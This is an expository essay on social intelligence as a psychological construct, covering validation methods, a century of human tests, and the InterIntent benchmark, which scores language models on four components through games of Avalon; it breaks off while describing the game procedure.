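# Social intelligence as a construct: measuring situational awareness, self-regulation, self-awareness and theory of mind

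## Social intelligence, its four proposed components and how psychologists test a construct

Social intelligence is the ability to understand people and deal with them wisely. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the 1920s, and they still disagree about whether it is a separate ability or ordinary intelligence applied to people. Researchers now ask the same question about AI systems. InterIntent, a test for language models (AI systems that read and write text), divides social intelligence into four components: situational awareness, self-regulation, self-awareness and theory of mind. Each component has its own history and tests, and most of that work was not meant to identify the parts of social intelligence. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what kind of evidence is needed to tell whether components like these belong together and whether they can be scored separately.

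### Thorndike's definition

Most later definitions of social intelligence go back to *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a magazine article by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920). Thorndike argued that people have several intelligences and that three are enough for practical purposes. Mechanical intelligence deals with objects such as guns, boats and lathes, and abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations". Thorndike thought that a person's ability was fairly consistent within each kind of intelligence and much less so between kinds. For example, a factory's best mechanic may make a bad foreman, whereas a successful politician would probably also have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. The last example fits awkwardly with the word "wisely", because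 a person can be good at managing people and use that ability to cheat them.

The definition has two parts, understanding people and acting well among them. Someone may be good at one and not the other, for example by reading a room accurately but still saying the wrong thing. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of attempts to measure the construct, Weis and Süß (2005) found only one other definition, from 1933, that included both parts, while the rest included just one. A 1927 definition refers to getting along with others, which is about acting, and one from 1947 refers to judging feelings, moods and motivation correctly, which is about understanding. In 1987 Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom defined social intelligence as what a person knows about the social world. Two tests of social intelligence can therefore measure different things.

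Thorndike also doubted that social intelligence could be tested at all. A child might pick out the worried face from a set of photographs, but Thorndike thought most social intelligence needs real people to respond to, time to adjust, and the use of face, voice and gesture. Thorndike assigned reasoning about people in general, as in history or sociology, to abstract intelligence. By that division, written questions, the cheapest kind of test to give, are at least partly tests of abstract intelligence when they ask about such things as how jealous colleagues tend to behave.

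### The four components and where they came from

Situational awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the idea its standard form in 1995, in work on pilots and other operators of complex systems. An operator can fail at any of the three steps: a pilot may miss a warning light, or see it and misread it, or read it correctly and not foresee the stall. The aim was to explain such errors and design better equipment, and nothing in the definition separates people from weather or instruments. (In AI safety the phrase has a second meaning, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.)

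Self-regulation is guiding one's own thoughts and actions to reach a goal. Bandura (1991), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*, split it into three parts: people monitor what they do, judge it against their own standards and their circumstances, and react with satisfaction or displeasure, which motivates their next attempt. Bandura wrote that without this process, people would turn like weathervanes with every passing social influence. The theory is mainly about motivation. In one experiment, people received feedback on how they were doing at a task. Those who set themselves no goal tried no harder than before, those who aimed to match their earlier effort did better, and those who aimed to beat it did best. People can do all of this alone. Bandura even describes how weak self-regulation might go with strong social skill, because people with weak personal standards, who adapt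 to whatever the situation seems to require, become adept at reading social cues.

The best-known test of self-awareness, meaning knowledge of one's own states, motives and dispositions, began with animals. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, describes an experiment that Gordon Gallup published in 1970. Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and put red dye on one brow and one ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until the mirror was returned, and then they used it to guide their fingers to the dye. Macaque monkeys never did so, even after three weeks with a mirror. Gallup and colleagues define self-awareness in its simplest form as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, which is much less than knowing one's motives. Most children pass a version of the test by the age of two, when they have little insight into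 why they do things.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, Sarah, short videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and offered her a pair of photographs, one of which showed the solution. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Matching objects could not explain the result, because the same objects appeared in every scene. Premack and Woodruff believed that Sarah understood what the actor wanted, but they accepted that this experiment alone could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence or choosing what she would have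 done herself. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen later used the idea, which he often called "mind-reading", to explain why autistic children often have difficulty working out what other people think.

Endsley wanted to reduce errors, Bandura to explain motivation, Gallup to compare species, and Premack and Woodruff to answer a question about apes. Definitions written for such different purposes were unlikely to fit together neatly, and they overlap conceptually. Premack and Woodruff define theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself as well as to others, which includes much of self-awareness. Bandura holds that self-knowledge gives direction to self-regulation. Gallup and colleagues go furthest, treating theory of mind as a by-product of self-awareness. In their example, a stranger carrying a large box walks towards a door. An onlooker who has been in that position knows from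 experience that the stranger means to go out and has no free hand, and so holds the door.

The four components are hard to separate in practice. Suppose Ana and Marcus are presenting a late project, and their manager asks why it is late. The cause is a mistake in Marcus's figures, which has made Ana furious. She notices that Marcus has gone quiet and that the manager keeps looking at the director, and she anticipates the next question. She says, "We found a problem in the figures late, and we'd like a day to check them before we give you a date." To say that, she had to notice what was happening in the meeting and anticipate what would come next (situational awareness), recognise her own anger (self-awareness), keep it out of her answer (self-regulation), and guess that Marcus expected blame while the manager mostly wanted a date (theory of mind). An observer who scored her on all four would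 be basing every score on the same sentence. She might also have said it just because she dislikes confrontation.

### Constructs and how to validate them

Psychologists can't observe theory of mind or self-regulation directly, so they infer them from behaviour on tests. They call such a quality a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A typing test needs no construct because typing is the skill the employer wants, but a test of self-regulation has no such direct standard to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed predicting what the quality should and should not be related to, and then testing those predictions.

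Psychologists test a construct mostly with correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, so sets with a correlation of 0.50 share 25 per cent of their variation.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, that patients with anxiety score highest among the diagnosed groups, and that scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims. Together, these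 results would support the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one. The case rests on a network of predictions, none of which proves it alone, and a researcher who keeps getting negative results has to give up the claim.

The same reasoning explains why a correct response can be worthless as evidence. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies in front of a mirror. Gallup and colleagues compared this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and pointed out that the pigeons never used the mirror to preen, as a bird that recognised itself should. In early tests of empathy, judges watched a person briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how a judge sees people in general, so a judge could score well without noticing anything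 about the particular person.

They add that people have to agree on what the construct is. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. This condition matters a great deal for social intelligence, because the same problem arises when one person equates it with understanding people and another equates it with handling them.

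Researchers often use factor analysis when they have many tests. This statistical method looks for a few underlying qualities, or factors, behind many correlated scores. A factor that raises or lowers nearly all the scores together is called a general factor. The researcher still has to interpret each factor, which is easy to get wrong. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a tester gives seven tests, and only vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another. The tester concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with wooden blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to depend on the same factor, so the tester has to reconsider that interpretation.

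### The table of traits and methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced a useful check on whether a test measures the intended construct. They started from the point that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, measures both honesty and how people fill in questionnaires. The part of a score that comes from the form of the test is called method variance.

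They asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality agree with one another. Discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities do not agree so closely that they measure the same thing. Their "classic case" of poor discriminant validity was the early tests of social intelligence, which correlated too highly with tests of general mental ability. Reliability is a less demanding standard than either kind of validity. It is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, such as taking the same test twice, whereas validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible.

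To see both at once, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a group of people take two tests of theory of mind and two of self-regulation. For each trait, one test uses written questions and the other uses a game. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities and the rest are correlations between tests.

| | Theory of mind, questions | Self-regulation, questions | Theory of mind, game | Self-regulation, game |
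|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory of mind, questions** | (0.80) | | | |
| **Self-regulation, questions** | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| **Theory of mind, game** | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| **Self-regulation, game** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria. First, the correlations for the same trait across methods should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Here they are 0.25, which is weak, though with a few hundred people it would not be due to chance. Second, these correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither trait nor method, and they do (0.25 against 0.15). Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they fall far short (0.25 against 0.60). Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of relations whatever the method, which needs at least three traits to check.

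If theory of mind and self-regulation were closely related, as the 0.60 might suggest, they should still correlate strongly when one is measured by questions and the other by the game. That correlation is only 0.15. Scores on the theory-of-mind questions predict scores on the self-regulation questions well, but they barely predict how well people read other minds in the game. This pattern would arise if careful readers did better on both sets of questions and experienced players did better on both game measures. Random error explains little of the low 0.25, since correcting for it, with reliabilities of 0.80, raises the correlation only to about 0.31.

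We can roughly estimate the size of these effects by treating each score as the sum of independent parts: something common to all four tests, the trait being tested, the test method, and a remainder.

- Tests with nothing else in common correlate 0.15, so the common part is 15 per cent of the variation.
- Tests of the same trait by different methods correlate 0.25, which leaves 10 per cent for the trait.
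- Tests of different traits by the same method correlate 0.60, which leaves 45 per cent for the method.

The remaining 30 per cent is random error and effects specific to a single test. The format accounts for more than four times as much as the trait. The table can't show whether the common part is real ability, but even if all of it were, the format would still account for more than ability does.

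A researcher who had only the game would have only the 0.60 correlation, which would look like good evidence for a general factor of social intelligence. The same problem applies to InterIntent, which takes its scores for all four components from one game.

Real tables can be worse than the invented one. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores for the same four traits on a word-association test correlated with the ratings at 0.10 to 0.16. Method variance usually exceeded trait variance in the studies Campbell and Fiske gathered, which they had not selected for poor results. Weis and Süß suspect that method also explains a substantial part of the results on social intelligence, and they recommend designs that measure several traits by several methods.

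Trait and method are harder to separate for social intelligence than for honesty or courtesy. Campbell and Fiske concede that the line between them depends on what the tester wants to measure, so one tester may study what another treats as a nuisance. Written questions mostly require understanding people, while a game requires acting among them, which is nearly the division Thorndike made. Some of the gap between the two formats might then reflect a real difference between these two parts of social intelligence. Two methods are not enough to test this. Researchers would need several different games and several kinds of question to see whether scores from unlike games still agree with one another more than they agree with scores from the questions.

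## Measuring social intelligence in people: the George Washington test and its successors

The philosopher John Dewey wrote about "social intelligence" in *Moral Principles in Education* (1909), eleven years before Thorndike. He used the term for the power to observe and comprehend social situations, and called the trained capacity to act in them "social power". Dewey was writing about what schools should teach, and proposed no test. Thorndike used "social intelligence" for both abilities. He thought it was easy to see in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, but doubted that a laboratory test could measure it.

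Thorndike's article helps explain why other psychologists tried anyway. By 1920 they could measure abstract intelligence, at least roughly, with printed questions and a stopwatch. Schools graded pupils this way, and the US Army had tested nearly two million recruits. A printed test of social intelligence could be given in the same way.

### The George Washington test

Fred Moss, Thelma Hunt and their colleagues at George Washington University brought out such a test in the late 1920s. They took social intelligence to be the ability to get along with others. It soon had a large public: Moss and Hunt analysed the scores of 7,000 people in Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, an article of 1927. A shortened edition from 1955, which Weis and Süß describe, has five parts:

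- **Judgment in social situations:** find a solution to a social problem.
- **Memory for names and faces:** study some photographs, then pick them out of a larger set.
- **Observation of human behaviour:** mark statements about how people behave as true or false.
- **Recognition of the mental states behind words:** read a remark and choose, from four options, the emotion or state of mind it reflects.
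- **Sense of humour:** choose the best ending for a joke.

In an invented example of the fourth kind of item, someone remarks, "I suppose you'll be wanting the good chair as well," and the test-taker chooses whether the speaker feels gratitude, resentment, fear or curiosity. Anyone who has read a few novels can recognize the resentment. But the printed remark leaves out tone of voice, facial expression and any history between the two people, so a person could answer correctly within seconds and still miss the same resentment in a real conversation.

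In 1928, Hunt reported that scores on the test were related to adults' occupational level, the number of activities students took part in, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with people. This is weak evidence that the test measures social intelligence, because intelligent people also tend to get better jobs. Hunt also found a correlation of 0.54 between the social test and a test of mental ability, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variation. Later studies found correlations of up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence, or nearly half the variation. A test of social intelligence should correlate more strongly with other measures of social intelligence than with verbal intelligence, but according to Weis and Süß, the scores showed no sign of agreeing with those other measures.

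Robert L. Thorndike, Edward's son, who then worked at George Washington University, examined the problem using factor analysis in 1936. He found that the parts of the social test depended heavily on the same general factor as the parts of the mental-ability test, so largely the same people did well on both.

People kept taking the George Washington test into the early 1960s, long after specialists had lost faith in it. In *History, Her Story*, Landy calls most of the research of those decades "largely mindless", a search for anything that would correlate with a popular but badly conceived test. Landy writes that most serious experts on testing, including Cronbach and the younger Thorndike, had dismissed it by 1960.

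The failure is weak evidence against a separate social ability. Someone who reads slowly or knows few words will do badly on almost any printed test, so a high correlation with verbal ability was likely whether or not social ability is separate.

### Guilford's picture tests

One remedy was to test social intelligence without words. The theory of J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist who had studied facial expressions in the 1920s, allowed for this. Guilford classified every intellectual task by three things: what the mind does (five operations, such as remembering or evaluating), what it works on (four kinds of content) and what it produces (six kinds of product, such as a class or a prediction). Multiplying these gives 120 abilities. One of the four kinds of content was behaviour, meaning what other people do and express, so social intelligence consisted of 30 abilities (five operations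 × six products).

Guilford's group concentrated on two of the five operations, so it never built tests for most of the 30 abilities. Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille spent five years building 23 tests of the first operation, understanding behaviour, from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings. In Expression Grouping, people see three faces and choose a fourth that belongs with them. In Missing Cartoons, they fill a gap in a comic strip. In Picture Exchange, they replace one photograph in a story to change the story's meaning. Social Translations is the only one of the published tests that relies on words. People read a remark and are told how the speaker and listener are related, then choose another pair for whom the remark would mean something different. For example, "That will do" is a compliment from a cook to an apprentice measuring flour, but a warning from a parent to a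 noisy child.

The early results were good. O'Sullivan and Guilford found no substantial correlation between the social tests and general intellectual ability. O'Sullivan recalls that all five factors they had predicted appeared in a battery of 47 tests, and in 1970 Cronbach accepted that at least one of them was clearly unique. The group published six of the 23 tests. They also defined six abilities for the second operation, producing one's own social behaviour, including keeping up a sequence of interactions with another person and altering one's expression. Weis and Süß found no extensive research that followed up this work, although it was the part of Guilford's scheme closest to acting wisely.

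Then the work nearly stopped, though none of the reasons O'Sullivan later gave is evidence against the tests. When Landy asked at a conference in 2005 why "that woman" had dropped such promising research, O'Sullivan stood up in the audience and answered that she had had a life to get on with. She later added that computer programs of the time could handle only 30 variables, that video was clumsy and expensive, and that psychologists had become more interested in visible behaviour than in hidden abilities.

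Other researchers found evidence against these tests. In 1982 Paul Probst found support for an independent social ability when he used six of the tests, but no common factor when he included other measures of social intelligence. In 1991 Ronald Riggio and colleagues gave people a published set of four of the tests, a standard vocabulary test and a questionnaire about social skills. Scores on the four tests fell on the same factor as vocabulary and were almost unrelated to scores on the questionnaire.

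Surprisingly, tests made mostly of pictures correlate with vocabulary, probably because they are still puzzles. One of the sample tests of abstract intelligence in Thorndike's article has people complete a series of geometric figures, and Missing Cartoons is much the same task with people in the figures. Weis and Süß cite a similar 1996 analysis by Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer, who argued that social tasks overlap with academic ones when the material is new to the person, when it contradicts what the person expects, and when the task is highly structured. Everyday social life is mostly familiar and has very little structure, and it doesn't give people a set of answers to choose from.

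### Answering questions and handling people

In 1978, Daniel Keating tested whether social intelligence is a separate ability by giving people three social tests, all of them verbal, and three academic ones. If it were, the social tests should have correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, but they did not. Factor analysis did not produce a coherent social factor either. Keating also asked participants' peers how well the participants functioned socially, and the social tests predicted these reports no better than the academic tests did. This last result is harder to explain away, because predicting social success is the main reason to have such a test.

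Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested something closer to everyday perception. They showed people photographs of a man and a woman and asked whether the two were a real couple or strangers posing together. In other photographs, of two people at work, they asked which one was the supervisor. These questions have factual answers, which is an advantage over asking people to choose the best ending to a joke. In a 1989 study by Barnes and Sternberg, scores correlated with people's reports of their own social competence but not with academic intelligence. A 1985 study using the same kind of task had produced less clear results.

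Other researchers observed people's behaviour instead of giving them test questions. Martin Ford and Marie Tisak (1983) interviewed participants and rated how effectively they spoke, whether they responded appropriately to the interviewer's questions, and how suitable their nonverbal behaviour was. They also collected measures of academic intelligence and reports of social skill from the participants and others. This time the social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic ones, and they formed a separate factor.

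Ford and Tisak's study is one of the better pieces of evidence for a separate social ability, but its weakness is that all its social measures were judgements of how a person comes across. Academic measures are usually test results or marks. A confident, likeable participant could get high ratings from the interviewer, acquaintances and themselves, and the resulting factor would look the same whether those ratings reflected skill or charm.

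In a related study a year later, Norman Frederiksen and colleagues had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. They found that performance had little to do with academic intelligence, and that some of the correlations were negative. Weis and Süß regard the negative correlations as a problem because different kinds of intellectual ability nearly always correlate positively, at least slightly. If people who reason well are worse at something, it may not be a form of intelligence. They also point out that both studies covered only interviews, and that neither showed convincingly that different measures of social skill agree.

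Lawrence Stricker and Donald Rock (1990) tested both halves of Thorndike's definition with the same material. Their participants watched video scenes of a subordinate talking to a superior. In one part, they replied aloud in the superior's place, and judges scored the replies for effectiveness and originality. In the other, they described the situation and its important features in writing, and judges scored the descriptions for accuracy. Stricker and Rock also measured nonverbal skill, academic intelligence and self-reported social intelligence.

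The correlations between the social performance measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. Even the most strongly correlated pair shared only about 14 per cent of their variation. The written descriptions correlated 0.30 with verbal intelligence, an academic measure, nearly as strongly as any two social measures correlated with each other. Davies, Stankov and Roberts also found little agreement between social measures in 1998, when scores on a test of interpreting short video scenes correlated −0.09 with scores on a test of identifying emotions in faces.

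### Crossing traits with methods

From 1995 researchers began to use Campbell and Fiske's design, which measures each trait by several methods, and to estimate the effects of trait and method separately. Wong and colleagues measured academic intelligence, social perception (reading what people feel) and social behaviour, which they judged from videotapes of a man and a woman meeting for the first time. Their model included separate factors for the methods, which should have reduced the effect of shared format on the correlations between traits. Social perception still correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with social behaviour (0.54).

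Later studies separated some abilities but not others. Jones and Day (1997) showed people ambiguous social scenes and had them list every interpretation they could think of. This social flexibility was related to academic problem solving but distinct from it, while knowledge about social life was not distinct. Lee and colleagues (2000), however, reported that social knowledge was distinct. Weis and Süß conclude from these studies that social intelligence has several parts. They are less sure what the parts are, because self-reports and performance tests of the same trait gave very different results, and because the self-reports were already included in the models and could not serve as an independent check.

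In *Reviving the search for social intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2007) left self-reports out of their model and tested 118 students on social understanding, social memory and social knowledge, using written, pictorial and video tasks. The three abilities formed separate factors and, apart from the memory tests, were largely unrelated to academic intelligence. In early results from this design, reported in 2005, the three factors correlated at 0.42 to 0.50, which would be consistent with something common to all three. But the only test of social knowledge at that stage was a written questionnaire for managers, so the design could not separate that ability from the test's format. The performance tests also did not agree with people's reports of their own social skills.

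A much larger effort followed at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) describes a battery that tests each of three abilities with four kinds of material: written language, spoken language, pictures and video. All the material came from real people in natural settings.

For social understanding, participants got to know eight people, one at a time, through scenes from each person's life. After each scene they rated what the person was feeling and thinking and how the person related to others present. After the last scene they rated the person's character. For social memory, they answered questions about details of conversations, letters and situations. For social perception, they pressed a key as soon as they noticed something specified in advance, such as a touch, eye contact or a disagreement.

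Scoring a test like this requires an answer key, and there are few good ways to get one. Weis used the eight people's own answers, so a participant did well by coming close to what the person had reported. This key comes from someone who was there, but people can be wrong about their own feelings and character, in which case a perceptive participant loses marks for the other person's lack of self-awareness. The usual alternative is to count the most common answer as correct. Weis found that the two methods correlated at between 0.31 and 0.78, depending on the material. At the low end, who counts as socially intelligent would depend largely on which key was used.

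Weis gave the battery to 126 university students and then to a more varied group of adults aged 23 to 40, and compared the results with scores on an established German intelligence test. The correlations in the two studies were as follows.

| | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and academic reasoning | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Social memory and academic memory | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social understanding and social memory | 0.35 | 0.20 |

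The top row was the best evidence so far for a social ability distinct from ordinary intelligence. Tests over the previous eighty years had correlated too highly with reasoning or vocabulary, but this one barely correlated with reasoning. Memory for social details, by contrast, seems much like memory for anything else. The bottom row is evidence against using a total score, because the two social abilities had little in common, and the study of adults did not support a general factor of social intelligence above them.

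A badly made test would also have a low correlation with reasoning. The understanding tasks in the adult study had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.85, so the scores were not mere noise, but they lacked agreement with an outside measure. Weis gave the adults a test of sensitivity to nonverbal signals, which should be related to understanding people, and the results did not support that relation. The written, spoken, pictorial and video tasks are also less independent than they look, because each of the eight people appeared in all four. A lucky first impression of someone could therefore help with every kind of task.

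In *New Findings About Social Intelligence*, Conzelmann and Süß (2013) reported two studies, with 127 and 190 participants, using a 22-task version of the same battery. Social understanding was again separate from academic intelligence, but the memory and perception tasks were not. They found no general factor of social intelligence and no factor of social perception. The work comes from the same group, and the first sample is almost exactly the size of Weis's, so the participants may be largely the same people. If so, this is a fuller analysis of the earlier results and adds little independent confirmation.

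Deciding which answers are correct has remained difficult since then. The University of Wuppertal's *Social Understanding*, which describes research building on the Magdeburg approach, lists finding and justifying the correct response among the major challenges for any test of this kind. Unlike an arithmetic test, a test of social intelligence may have to be scored by consensus or by asking the people being judged how they felt.

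### The Tromsø scale and the trouble with self-report

The Magdeburg battery takes a great deal of equipment and time. Asking people how good they are with others takes much less of both. In *The Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale*, Silvera, Martinussen and Dahl (2001) set out to make a short questionnaire because the existing tests were complex and the definitions were in dispute. In their first study, they asked professional psychologists what social intelligence meant and worked out a definition that the psychologists could agree on. In the second, they tested a large pool of statements and kept 21, which fell into three factors. A third study confirmed that the measure was stable.

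People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (extremely poorly) to 7 (extremely well). Each factor has seven statements, so scores run from 7 to 49. Unfavourable statements count in reverse, so that a higher score always means more social intelligence. PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological studies, lists all the statements and the average scores from the original research.

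| Factor | An example | Wording of the seven statements | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social information processing | "I understand other peoples' feelings." | All favourable | 33.09 | 32.29 |
| Social skills | "I fit in easily in social situations." | Three favourable, four unfavourable | 33.20 | 32.79 |
| Social awareness | "I find people unpredictable." | All unfavourable | 37.52 | 36.35 |

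The third column gives a reason to doubt that social information processing and social awareness are separate factors. Every statement under the first describes a strength, and every statement under the second describes a weakness. For example, "I can predict other peoples' behavior" is under social information processing and "I find people unpredictable" is under social awareness, although they are nearly opposites. Some people agree readily with whatever they read, and some find it easier to deny a weakness than to claim a strength. These habits could split the statements into two factors even if they all measured the same thing. The split may still be partly real, but the statements as worded can't show that it is. The same doubt affects InterIntent, which later drew on the scale for its four components.

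Grieve and Mahar (2013), in *Can social intelligence be measured?*, gave an English translation to 328 people and found the same three factors. In a sample of 116, scores were strongly related to empathy, emotional intelligence and political skill, and they were very stable over two weeks. Scores were only weakly related to a measure of people's tendency to try to look good, and among men there was no relation.

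That last check deals with people who flatter themselves on purpose, but not with people who are sincerely mistaken, which is easy to be in this area. One of the Tromsø statements is "I have often hurt others without realizing it." To rate it accurately, a person has to have found out later about hurt they didn't notice causing at the time. Someone who never finds out will give the same answer as someone who never hurts anyone. People who are bad at reading others are less likely to find out, since the evidence is mostly other people's reactions.

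The averages in the table are also above the midpoint of 28 on all three factors, and highest for social awareness. The typical respondent therefore reports being fairly good with people, but there is no way to check this from a questionnaire alone. Scores above the midpoint don't prove that people overrate themselves, because the midpoint is the middle of the rating scale, not the level of an average person.

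Self-reports of social intelligence have mostly agreed poorly with performance tests. Riggio's questionnaire on social skills had almost no relation to Guilford's tests, and Weis and Süß found no agreement between their tests and several questionnaires. Personality, which they measured with scales of extraversion, openness and agreeableness, largely explained the questionnaire scores. In a 1990 study by Brown and Anthony, people rated themselves and were rated by their peers on both social behaviour and personality. Factor analysis put all the self-ratings in one group and all the peer ratings in another, so the ratings depended more on who made them than on which of the two was being rated.

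However, Ford and Tisak, and Barnes and Sternberg, found that self-reports did correlate with performance. Even so, Weis and Süß suggest treating self-report as a measure of typical behaviour and performance tests as a measure of the best a person can do. Confidence probably belongs in a description of typical behaviour, since people who expect to do well with strangers talk to more of them. The Tromsø scale's correlations with empathy and political skill do not show whether it measures ability either, if people also reported those traits on questionnaires, as they usually do.

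### A real ability, no separate ability, or a body of knowledge

Weis quotes Landy's 2006 conclusion that the search for social intelligence had been long, frustrating and fruitless. Psychologists who think the ability exists can explain most of the failures. The George Washington test measured reading, Guilford's tests were puzzles, and questionnaires measure confidence. When researchers watched people in interviews, or asked them about real people in real situations, they did find a distinct ability. On this reading, Thorndike was right in 1920 that social intelligence exists but is hard to measure in a laboratory.

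This explanation can fit almost any result. If social tests correlate with academic ones, a defender can say they were too academic, and if they don't correlate with each other, that they were poor tests. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, repeated negative results should eventually count against the construct. A defender needs two very different social tests whose scores correlate well, and such pairs are scarce in the studies reviewed here.

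The opposing view is that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to people. This fits Keating's results and the history of the George Washington test. It fits the Magdeburg results badly, because social understanding hardly correlated with reasoning, and it doesn't explain the negative correlations among Frederiksen's would-be doctors well. A more defensible version is that people have a number of narrow social skills, some of which depend on general intelligence and some on temperament or practice, with no single ability uniting them. This fits the evidence best at present. It would explain why social memory correlates with ordinary memory, why judging faces and judging scenes can be unrelated, and why two analyses of the Magdeburg battery found no general factor. It also means that one overall score for social intelligence has less support than separate scores for its parts.

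Cantor and Kihlstrom rejected the idea of scoring social intelligence. In their chapter *Social Intelligence* (2000), they note that "intelligence" can mean either the ability to learn and reason or a body of information, as in the Central Intelligence Agency. Thorndike and the test-makers used the first meaning, but Cantor and Kihlstrom use the second, to refer to what a person knows about the social world. According to the 2020 *Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* chapter on the subject, this knowledge includes both facts and know-how, which people use in dealing with others, especially when they pursue the tasks that matter most in their lives.

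On this view, a psychologist would ask what people know, how they use that knowledge and whether it serves their purposes. A hospice nurse and a used-car dealer may both be very good with people, but it makes little sense to ask which has more social intelligence, since they have different knowledge and different goals. Low correlations between tests are then not a problem, because there is no reason to expect someone who knows a lot about grief to know a lot about haggling.

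Social knowledge is harder to test than an ability, though. Weis and Süß note that what counts as social knowledge depends on culture and situation, so a fair test would first need a classification of social situations, which nobody had. Some of the knowledge is also tacit, so people act on it without being able to state it when asked. Cantor and Kihlstrom preferred open questions to ones with a single correct answer, and in 2002 Lee and colleagues tried this by showing people photographs of well-known figures such as Oprah Winfrey and having them write as full a description as they could. They scored each description by counting the different characteristics in it.

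## InterIntent: one game used to score all four components

Thorndike wanted tests of social intelligence to use live interaction, which is hard to arrange with people but easy with language models. A researcher can have five models play a game and record everything they write, including what each one writes privately before it speaks. *INTERINTENT* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) did this with Avalon, a board game of hidden loyalties, and scored each model separately on the four components.

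### Where the list of four comes from

Liu and colleagues write that social intelligence "usually includes four key components" and cite *The Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale* for the list, but the four components are not in that paper. The scale has three factors: social information processing, social skills and social awareness. The first is close to theory of mind, and the third resembles situational awareness mainly in name. None of the three covers steering oneself towards a goal (self-regulation) or knowing one's own motives (self-awareness). "Usually" is also too strong, since researchers have rarely agreed on how to divide social intelligence.

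Liu and colleagues take their definitions of the components from Endsley, Bandura, a chapter by Gallup and others, and Baron-Cohen. They also credit Thorndike with a definition of social intelligence that covers managing "one's own and others' actions", although Thorndike's was only about other people. Without the added reference to one's own actions, it is hard to see why two of the four components should be about the self.

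Other well-known lists overlap with this one. In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner treated interpersonal intelligence, which is about other people, and intrapersonal intelligence, which is about oneself, as two separate intelligences. In 1998 Daniel Goleman, a psychologist and journalist, listed self-awareness, self-regulation, motivation, empathy and social skill as parts of emotional rather than social intelligence. His later book on social intelligence divides it into social awareness, which is what people sense about others, and social facility, which is what they do with it. The management writer Karl Albrecht's 2006 list has situational awareness, presence, authenticity, clarity and empathy. Three of the four component names appear in Goleman's 1998 list or Albrecht's, and empathy is related to the fourth, theory of mind. But Liu and colleagues cite none of these writers, so the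 resemblance may be a coincidence.

The four components may still be a good list despite their weak grounding in earlier work, but the support for them has to come from the scores themselves.

### The game

Avalon takes five to ten players. Liu and colleagues used the five-player version, in which three players are loyal and two are evil. The evil players, Morgana and the Assassin, know each other. On the loyal side, Merlin knows who is evil. Percival knows that one of two players is Merlin and the other is Morgana, but not which is which. The Servant knows nothing about the other players' roles.

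In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, the players discuss it, and everyone votes. If most of them agree, the team members secretly choose success or failure, and a single vote for failure makes the quest fail. The first side to win three quests wins the game, but if that is the loyal side, the Assassin may guess which player is Merlin, and a correct guess gives the game to the evil side. Merlin therefore has to guide the loyal players without seeming to know too much. Liu and colleagues added a step that lets the leader change the team after the discussion.

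They ran 40 games with GPT-3.5 and five with GPT-4, using versions that OpenAI released in November 2023. Before speaking, each player goes through six steps:

1. It guesses the other players' roles and intentions.
2. It chooses its own intentions from a fixed list.
3. It writes private thoughts and a draft speech.
4. It considers how the others would take the draft.
5. It may change its intentions.
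6. It writes its final thoughts and speech, and the others see only the speech.

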